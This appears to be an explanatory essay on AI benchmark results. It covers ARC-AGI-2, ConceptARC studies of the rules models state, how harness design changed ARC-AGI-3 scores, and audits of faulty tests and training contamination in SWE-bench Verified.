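### ARC-AGI-2, from 24% to 91% in a year

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder rules. Its makers kept a task only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. In December 2024, early data suggested that o3 might score under 30% on it. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24.03%.

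Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private tasks, and four teams passed the 85% target set in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. The systems ran offline, so they could not look anything up. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. ARC Prize had already decided that this would be the last official competition to use ARC-AGI-2.

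*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a highly ranked system built around an open language model from the Qwen family. Several agents work separately on a puzzle, each writing and testing a program that turns the "before" grids into the "after" grids. Another component then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many small choices in design and training rather than any single idea.

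ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a limit for entrants of $50 of computation for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task, compared with $17 per task for o3 on an easier test. The foundation treats cost per task as a key measure of efficiency, but this differs from efficiency in Chollet's definition, because a system can be very cheap to run after a great deal of training. Frieder's system used a large pre-trained model, which was trained further on its own attempts for one of the selected entries. Faisal also reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, which may be as interesting as the winning score under Chollet's definition.

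ARC Prize describes both of these benchmarks as tests of "passive fluid intelligence", and its newer ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with interactive games.

### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

An agent that tests its program against the demonstrations can rule out programs that don't fit them, but it can't tell whether a program that fits expresses the idea the puzzle's designer intended. The same problem arose with "replace the last letter with d" in the letter-string puzzles. Beger and colleagues tried to find out how often models solve grid puzzles with unintended rules that fit the demonstrations.

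Beger's team used ConceptARC, which Mitchell and two colleagues published in 2023. It covers 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", with ten tasks for each concept and three test grids per task. Beger's team counts each test grid as a separate task, for a total of 480. The designers meant the tasks to be easy for people. Each depends on one main idea, so it is fairly clear what a solver is supposed to notice.

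The models were o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each had one attempt per task and had to give both the finished grid and a rule in ordinary English. The models received the grids either as rows of digits from 0 to 9, one for each colour, or as pictures. The team ran both versions with and without access to Python. They gave all three models a medium reasoning allowance and also ran o3 on a low one.

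The human results came from the 2023 study, whose participants saw pictures, drew their answers with an editing tool and described their rules. The researchers kept a rule only if the participant's grid was correct.

Beger's team then sorted the rules by hand. A rule was "correct-intended" if it captured the designers' idea, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and "incorrect" if it did not fit the demonstrations. Four people independently classified the same 192 rules, and any two of them agreed about 85% of the time.

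### Removing the top and bottom objects

In one ConceptARC task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. One participant wrote exactly that, and Claude gave an equivalent rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule differed from the intended one but still fitted the demonstrations, so the team classed it as unintended. o3 proposed deleting every shape of the smallest size, which did not fit all the demonstrations.

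The following made-up grid, with its objects listed from top to bottom, shows how Gemini's rule can work and o3's fail.

| Object | Colour number | Cells | Intended rule | Gemini's rule | o3's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 4 | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Yellow | 4 | 9 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Green | 3 | 4 | Keep | Keep | Remove |
| Red | 2 | 4 | Remove | Remove | Remove |

Three objects tie for smallest, and blue and red happen to have the lowest colour numbers. If the blue and green objects swapped colours, the intended rule would remove the top object, now green, and the red one at the bottom. Gemini's rule would still remove blue and red, so it would leave the top object and delete the blue one in the middle. In the actual test, Gemini's grid for this task was wrong.

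An unintended rule can also produce the right grid. Another task shows a row of colours and asks for a single cell in the middle colour. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often and take the one with the second-smallest colour number. Gemini's rule was very similar. Both models gave the right answer, so anyone who scored only the grid would credit them with understanding "middle".

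### Higher scores without better rules

With text input and no Python, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, slightly more than the human participants' 73%.

Beger and colleagues report the rules for all three models from the runs with Python, where o3 scored 75.6%. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. In the run without Python, where o3 scored 77.1%, its share was almost 32%.

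The table compares correct grids with intended rules in the runs with Python, and includes intended rules even when the grid was wrong. The text figures for rules follow from the percentages that Beger's team published.

| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
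| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the tasks were given as text, o3 produced correct grids about 20 percentage points more often than Claude, but the two models gave the intended rule about equally often. Part of the gap in grids exists because Claude often laid out its grid in a way the scorer rejected. In the run without Python, accepting other layouts raised Claude's score from 60.2% to 72.5%.

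More reasoning had a similar effect on o3. With text inputs and no Python, going from low to medium effort raised its share of correct grids from 68.3% to 77.1%. By the team's percentages, its share of intended rules rose by only about one point, while its share of unintended rules that fitted the demonstrations rose by almost eight. The extra effort seems to have helped o3 more in finding a rule that worked than in finding the intended one. These are single runs, so the sizes of the changes are uncertain.

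With images, the scores instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. All three models stated that rule more often than they produced the right grid. Without Python, o3 at medium effort got only 5.6% of the image grids right but stated the intended rule for about 30%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Python helped o3 by letting it read the picture with image-processing software.

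A low image score is therefore poor evidence that a model can't form the abstraction. It resembles the cases Millière and Rathkopf describe, in which something incidental to an ability hides it. Producing the answer grid is a separate demand, even when the tasks are presented as text. On tasks about counting, where the answer is usually a small grid, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%. On tasks about cleaning up a messy picture, where the solver has to reproduce almost the whole grid, o3 scored 46.7% and people scored 89%.

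### How much the stated rules can show

The true difference between o3 and the human participants could be a good deal smaller than the 20 points between 27% and 7%. About 19% of the participants' correct grids came with a missing or unclear rule, and the 7% doesn't count these as bad rules. If all of them had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, because people who didn't write a clear rule may still have understood the puzzle.

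People also saw pictures, while the models in this comparison read digits. A blue square and a red one have no inherent order, but the digits 1 and 2 that a model receives in their place do. People might use the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits, but no one has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing the inference from a high score on text to humanlike abstraction, which fails whatever people would do with digits. The study is therefore better evidence against that inference than of a difference between human and machine minds.

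Some of the unintended rules are better than others. For a task about "inside and outside", Gemini's rule was to check whether a cell touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid, which is a reasonable way to find what lies outside most closed shapes. Millière and Rathkopf would ask whether a rule works on new cases, and by that standard this one is much closer to a real grasp of the concept than a rule about colour numbers.

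A model may not have used the rule it stated. Beger's team found that the rule matched the grid in over 90% of the answers they checked, and they take this as evidence that the rules are a reasonable guide to the model's method. The argument is weak for correct grids, because the intended rule and the unintended one both lead to the same grid, so a match can't show which the model followed. The model might also have found the answer some other way and made up a rule afterwards.

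The wrong grids are more informative than the right ones. When o3 received the tasks as text and could use Python, 52% of its wrong grids came with an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. Its grids nearly always matched its stated rules, so in most of these cases it presumably applied the unintended rule. A model that understood the task but described it oddly would not make that mistake.

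A further experiment does not rely on stated rules. The team took the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&" without changing anything else, and gave both versions to OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, the score fell from 77.2% to 63.2% and from 80.8% to 67.1%. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits. Some of the fall may have occurred because a language model finds symbols harder to read in a grid, much as shuffled alphabets may have added a problem with counting. GPT-5.2 also kept about four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of its success there did not depend on the digits.

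The three models in the main study date from the first half of 2025, and the team did not test them at high effort, so their results can't show how often the systems that passed 85% in December 2026 rely on unintended rules. But those systems may be easier to check. The winning entries are open source, and when an entry solves puzzles by writing programs, as Frieder's does, researchers can read the program that produced an answer and run it on the same puzzle with the colours changed.

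### 1,600 new puzzles

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so its tasks may be in the training data of recent models. It also has only three test grids per task, so a partly right rule can easily pass. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems with a program that generates new tasks. Each task combines a layout (what is in the grid), a selector (which objects the rule applies to) and an action (what happens to them). For example, the layout might surround a yellow rectangle with red dots, the selector might pick whatever is inside the rectangle, and the action might turn it green.

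The resulting benchmark, ConceptARC-100, has 100 tasks for each of the 16 concepts. Every task has three demonstrations and ten test grids. The team reviewed all the tasks by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

Mondorf and colleagues tested only open models, using text. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.21% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23.17%. When the team pooled all the models' answers, all ten grids were solved in 68.88% of the tasks, which suggests that impossible puzzles are not the main reason Qwen's figure was so low.

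The team concludes that the models struggle to apply a rule consistently. That describes the results accurately, but failing one grid in ten doesn't necessarily mean that the rule was wrong. As in the Tower of Hanoi, occasional slips add up. A solver that has the right rule but slips on 5% of grids would complete all ten only 60% of the time. But if Qwen had the same 63% chance on every grid, it would complete only about 1% of tasks, so it must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others. Sorting the errors, as Beger's team did for o3, would show how many came from a wrong rule and how many from mistakes in drawing the grid.

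Mondorf and colleagues also trained a model of just 18 million parameters on the demonstrations alone. It solved 17.59% of the test grids and completed 2% of the tasks. With 24 demonstrations per task instead of three, it solved 77.4% of the grids and completed 58.3% of the tasks, more than any of the large models. The comparison is unequal because the large models saw only three demonstrations. The result illustrates Chollet's warning that experience can produce a high score.

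Finally, to see how the models represent the tasks internally, the team recorded Qwen's activity just after it had read the third demonstration. They then checked whether tasks that shared a feature produced more similar activity than tasks that didn't. A score of 50% would mean no relation. In the layer where the grouping was clearest, the score was 73.4% for tasks with the same action, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, 64.5% for tasks with the same ConceptARC concept, and 57.7% for tasks with the same selector. The score for actions hardly changed when the team compared only tasks that looked alike, so visual similarity doesn't explain most of it.

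This is evidence that the model forms abstractions that hold across quite different puzzles, though mostly not the ones ConceptARC was designed around. The weak result for selectors may be related to Gemini's error in the task with the top and bottom objects, where it was right that two objects should disappear but wrong about which ones. But Gemini is a different model, and Mondorf and colleagues point out that their evidence is only correlational. They suggest altering the model's internal activity on one task to resemble its activity on another group of tasks, then checking whether it applies that group's operation.

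## ARC-AGI-3: one model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of small computer games. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning, without the worked examples that come with every puzzle in ConceptARC and ARC-AGI-2.

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the format. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn it can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. A model gets almost no guidance beyond "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

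Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps another 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for its contest. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level without having seen the game before. So when ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

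### Counting moves

The score compares the model's number of moves with a human baseline, which is roughly the middle result among the people who completed the level. If the baseline is h moves and the model takes a moves, the level score is (h/a)², so a model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 0.25. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

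Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth, for a total of 15. Suppose a model plays such a game as follows.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's moves | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | Not completed | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not reached | 0% |

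Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 15%. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Beating the baseline on a level raises the score for that level slightly, but the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

A middling score is hard to interpret without more detail. A model that finished all five levels in twice the baseline number of moves would get 25%. One that matched the baseline on three levels and then got stuck would get 40%.

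### What GPT-5.6 Sol had forgotten

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays by two models that could barely play the games. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.8% on the semi-private games in July. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Alberto called this score "scandalously bad and scandalously good". Both descriptions fit, since the score was about 18 times GPT-5.5's but still very low for games that members of the public had solved.

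The failure puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved a long-standing problem in graph theory and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the failure to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written alongside them, but it had to work out the game again on every turn.

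The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells and each takes at least one character, so the record could hold at most 42 grids. In a long game, the model would lose access to its early experiments, from which it may have learned the controls.

OpenAI changed both settings. Its version kept Sol's private reasoning from turn to turn and used compaction, which replaces old material with a summary when the record gets too long. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored about 48%.

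The 13.3% and 38.3% scores can be compared fairly because the model and the games were the same. It is harder to say what Sol would have scored on the semi-private games with the new settings. ARC Prize's April report describes the public games as easier, which fits Sol's scores with the official harness of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. But ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder.

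This also weakens a later claim, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that OpenAI's 38.3% beat the 30.2% Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored. ARC Prize's official scores come from the semi-private set, so the two models played different games and used different harnesses.

Chollet conceded most of OpenAI's point in his reply. He said that harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" were unacceptable, but that general settings available to every customer were fine. He agreed that comparisons could be uneven if each company used its own settings, but thought this was tolerable if everyone reported the settings and the cost.

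### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives all models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory. It keeps the model's private reasoning between turns, in a form outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations into summaries. Compaction loses some information too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that a summary can leave out details such as why an earlier attempt failed.

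ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

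Going from medium to maximum effort raised the score by 24 points with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. ARC Prize uses single runs, not averages, so the small differences between the adapter scores may be noise. More effort also cost less because Astra needed fewer moves, and each move is a paid request to the model.

In the most surprising run reported in TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning switched off, 34 points more than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter presumably had little or no private reasoning to keep in that run, so its advantage may have come mostly from preserving the visible conversation, in which the model can still work things out. Either way, the result supports OpenAI's account of Sol's trouble. A player that has to reconstruct the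 game on every turn needs much more thought than one that remembers it.

### Why 99.9% and 7.8% don't compare

OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%. According to a footnote, Astra ran with the two changed settings, which "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". Sol's figure came from the official harness without those changes. Many outlets repeated the comparison, and TNW admits its launch coverage did so without the caveat.

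The 92-point gap combines a change of model and a change of harness. With the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, or 55 points. Giving Astra the adapter added another 37. This division is rough because OpenAI reports the best score at any level of effort, and Astra's best runs with the two harnesses used different levels. At high effort with both harnesses, the adapter added 45 points. A full comparison would also require Sol's score on the semi-private games with its reasoning kept. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol on the public games suggests that this score would be far above 7.8% but far below Astra's.

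So Astra was a great improvement on Sol by any reading. What the launch table exaggerated was how badly the older model had played.

### A common harness or the company's own

ARC Prize originally argued for a minimal harness because people can write their own knowledge of a game into the software, and the score then partly measures the programmers. To demonstrate this, it released a "harness" that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build general harnesses after seeing only three of the public games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation argued that a truly general system shouldn't need this kind of help, just as its human testers had needed no briefing or tools.

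That argument is strong against harnesses that contain strategies, but it has little force against OpenAI's settings, which contain nothing about games. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier. If they had forgotten it after each move and had only a few notes to work from, they would surely have needed more moves too. Letting a model keep its reasoning makes the comparison with people closer to what Firestone calls a species-fair test.

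The case for the common harness is stronger when comparing models with each other, because the companies' adapters may differ in quality and a better score might then reflect a better summariser. But the common harness still favours models that are good at leaving themselves useful notes, and OpenAI trains its models on the assumption that their earlier reasoning will remain available. The Decoder also raises the possibility that ARC Prize tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

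OpenAI's argument that a test should match ordinary use is convincing for anyone deciding whether to use the product. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex keep past reasoning, so most customers would not encounter a model without it. TNW replies that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. However, any developer can switch on the same features. The disagreement is about what counts as part of the model. If that includes its past reasoning, the Standard harness was removing part of what it was testing.

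ARC Prize now publishes the two results separately and describes them as answers to "different evaluation questions". This is sensible, because the Standard score measures how well a model plays with only its own notes, while the adapter score measures how well it plays with the memory its maker designed for it.

### Who deserves the credit for Schema

Outside teams did much more than keep a model's reasoning. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which the model writes its theory of the game as a computer program. The program takes the current grid and a move and predicts what will happen next.

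The harness first replays every past move through the program and reports each wrong prediction, so the model can correct its theory without making more moves in the game. The model can then search inside the program for a route to its goal. When it plays the route in the real game, the harness checks each result against the program's prediction and cancels the remaining moves at the first mismatch. In one game, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue, which showed the model that it had missed a rule about colours.

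On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema, compared with 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding tool. It used 57% as many moves as the human baseline. Sol also improved, and its results can be compared with OpenAI's.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness, in OpenAI's test | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept and old context compacted | 38.3% |
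| Codex, with saved notes and the ability to run code | 62.3% |
| Schema | 96.7% |

Two teams ran the tests, which may have differed in other ways, such as the limit on moves. Still, Sol's two scores on the same set of games are 83 points apart, which makes it hard to speak of a single score for the model.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments and only need the right harness to use it. Their results partly support this. The model writes the program, decides what to investigate and chooses how to search, and nobody tells it the rules of the game. The score also depends on the model, since the older Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 86.1% with Schema.

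But the designers also made an important contribution. In a further test on the ten hardest games, Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full harness. Replacing the program with ordinary prose lowered the score to 58.8%, and removing the check during play lowered it to 52.4%. Without that check, the model once acted as if it could use a refuelling station twice. It made 42 more moves after the first sign that something was wrong, then ran out of energy. The harness made the model stop to think after a surprise, which is a large part of what people mean by learning from experience.

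Schema's score also comes from public games, which its designers could study. The Duke harness shows that such a result may not carry over to hidden games. But Schema also worked on DiG-bench, a different set of games played in text. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public DiG-bench games with Schema and 11 with a basic harness. This is good evidence that Schema contains a general method, not just tricks for ARC-AGI-3. The method is still the contribution of the people who wrote it, though, and users who don't install Schema won't benefit from it.

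Less information is available about Nvidia's harness, but TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% without it and cleared every level with it. That doesn't guarantee a score of 100%, since the score depends on the number of moves. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reports 99.95% with a simpler design that keeps the game's history in an external log and lets the model look up the relevant parts. The research behind it found that this approach achieved similar scores to Schema and another specialised harness with between a sixth and a quarter as many paid tokens. If a searchable log does nearly as well as an elaborate system for testing theories, much of the earlier models' problem was probably the lack of a reliable memory.

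Astra's result suggests the same thing. ARC Prize gave it no tools and no instructions to build a theory, yet saw it turn the games into compact sets of logical rules and invent its own shorthand for tracking them. This is close to what Schema makes other models do. ARC Prize had predicted in April that models would absorb the best general ideas from harnesses, as they had already absorbed chain of thought. By September, the model itself was doing at least some of the work that would have been credited to a harness designer in the summer.

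### What ARC Prize says about general intelligence

OpenAI's launch post quotes ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Astra had used fewer moves than the median tested human on 96% of levels. TNW reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI was lacking.

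These statements are consistent. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Its games cover a narrow range of skills, with no language and no time pressure, and the score measures only one kind of efficiency. If the 99.9% run covered all 55 semi-private games, it cost about $340 a game. ARC Prize designed the games so that a person could finish one in about 20 minutes.

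It is also uncertain which skill makes the games hard. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that success depends more on perception than on planning, because the model receives the picture as rows of numbers. ARC Prize had ruled this out in April, based on the Duke result. But that result shows only that a model could read the grids well enough in one game when someone gave it a suitable strategy.

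Training is another uncertainty. ARC Prize believes that developers' models have absorbed a great deal of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, accidentally or deliberately. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, though its instructions did not include that color code. A company could also generate huge numbers of games similar to the public ones and train a model on them, which by Chollet's definition would make the same score much less impressive. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this for Astra, but its footnote covers only the settings, not the training.

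### The scores in December 2026

ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table doesn't name the harness, and the same column still shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6, so a reader could easily repeat the mistake in OpenAI's launch table. Faisal gives much lower Standard scores for three recent models. In the comparison below, Fable's higher score comes from ARC Prize's table and was presumably obtained with Anthropic's adapter.

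| Model | Provider Adapter | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

With adapters, the strongest models score close to the maximum. With the Standard harness, their scores still differ clearly, and the top two models switch places. Smaller and cheaper models still score lower. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September.

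Contest entrants had to work without internet access and on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Frieder's system, which reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, ran an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours. Its agents tried short series of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. They could reread these files when the original conversation was no longer available, whereas the Standard harness relies mostly on the model's notes for memory.

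ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, with tasks that should require new ideas as well as the discovery of existing rules. ARC Prize will face the same choice about memory. If it again reports scores from both harnesses, Claude could rank above GPT on one and below it on the other. A company choosing between them would do best to use the score from the harness that matches how it intends to run the model.

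## SWE-bench Verified: test scores and usable code

For about two years, companies releasing a new model usually quoted its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. Because these tasks are much closer to paid work than the games in ARC-AGI-3, readers can mistake the score for the share of such work that a model can do. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) imagines an engineering director who sees "70%" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around it.

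Evidence from early 2026 counts against treating SWE-bench Verified scores as a measure of how well models write usable code. OpenAI found that many of the tests were faulty and that models had seen some of the answers in training. METR (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests.

### From a bug report to a task

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can report a problem. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, called a patch, often with tests, which are short programs that check whether the code now works correctly. If the project's maintainers approve the patch, they merge it into the project.

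SWE-bench, released in 2023, builds its tasks from resolved issue reports in 12 software projects written in Python. The model receives the text of a report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a patch. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests on the patched code. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch broke other features. The model never sees the tests, and its patch must pass all of them.

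In one bug report, a function in SymPy, an algebra library, crashed when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The hidden test runs the function on that text and checks that it returns the right expression, so any correct fix will pass.

Other tasks were much less fair. One was based on a report that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored a setting called "copy". To pass the hidden test, the model's code had to issue a warning that the setting would be removed, in the exact words that the programmers had agreed on in a later discussion. The model couldn't see that discussion, so it had almost no chance of passing.

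OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers checked 1,699 of the original tasks for vague reports and unfair tests. Three people rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and the final 500 came from the rest. The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Easier tasks may explain part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as they should if the developers had removed impossible ones.

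The developers also estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take under 15 minutes to fix and only 45 would take over an hour. Even a perfect score would therefore mostly show skill at small repairs.

### OpenAI's audit

By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

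In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were so narrow that they accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, a task from the code-checking tool Pylint required a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem report. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things the problem report didn't mention. One SymPy patch had fixed three problems, but the task described only one of them, so models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

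The 59.4% figure does not describe the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with. The 82 tasks OpenAI found faulty are 16.4% of the 500. o3 reliably passed the 362 tasks OpenAI did not audit, so their tests weren't impossible, but some could be too lenient, and an audit of failures won't find those.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's chain of thought described the setting as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did introduce it in version 4.1.

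OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with 15 turns to draw out details. Because GPT-5 could see the answers, another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced material from some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the report and the fix when given only a task's identification number.

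This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI reported neither the number of contaminated tasks nor a score without them. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI also kept its labels for individual tasks private, so outsiders can't calculate a corrected score. OpenAI had a commercial interest too, since Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. But anyone can check the published examples, and OpenAI was criticising a benchmark it had helped to create.

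### Why the faults matter more near the top

Suppose the 82 tasks are faulty and the other 418 are sound. The table shows the scores of a model that fails every faulty task and a model that passes 31 of them, the number of near-impossible tasks GPT-5.2 solved.

| Sound tasks solved | Score with no faulty tasks passed | Score with 31 faulty tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| 80% | 66.9% | 73.1% |
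| 95% | 79.4% | 85.6% |
| 100% | 83.6% | 89.8% |

The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points in every row. When one model solved half of the sound tasks and another solved 80%, the better model led by 25 points, too much for a six-point bonus to reverse. But a model that solves 95% of the sound tasks is only about four points behind a perfect one, so the bonus puts it ahead.

The two faults also reinforce each other. A programmer who has never seen the Pylint fix has little reason to choose the name "get_annotation", but a model that has memorized the fix can reproduce the name. Once a model has solved nearly all the sound tasks, it can raise its score mainly by recalling or guessing what the faulty tests require. The six-point rise that led OpenAI to investigate is about the same size as the bonus in the table. Memory may have caused the rise, but the score alone can't show whether it did.

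### What maintainers thought of the passing patches

The audit left open whether the tests let bad code through. To find out, METR recruited four active maintainers to review 296 AI patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues. Two were from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. Most of the patches had passed the hidden tests. The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

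The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had originally merged, without being told which patches were human. They accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in their normal work, but ignored any lack of new tests. This exception favoured the models, which hadn't been asked to write any.

The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had originally been merged. METR therefore treats 68% as the best result one could expect and divides the models' acceptance rates by it. After that adjustment, the rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points without it.

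The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. They may have recognised some of the human patches because these were already in their projects, which would make the gap look larger than it is. They also reviewed the patches without the automatic checks that normally run on new ones. Only four maintainers took part, but the gap appeared in all three projects.

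Some rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests. Others broke something else in the project, or worked but were badly written. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were only matters of code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

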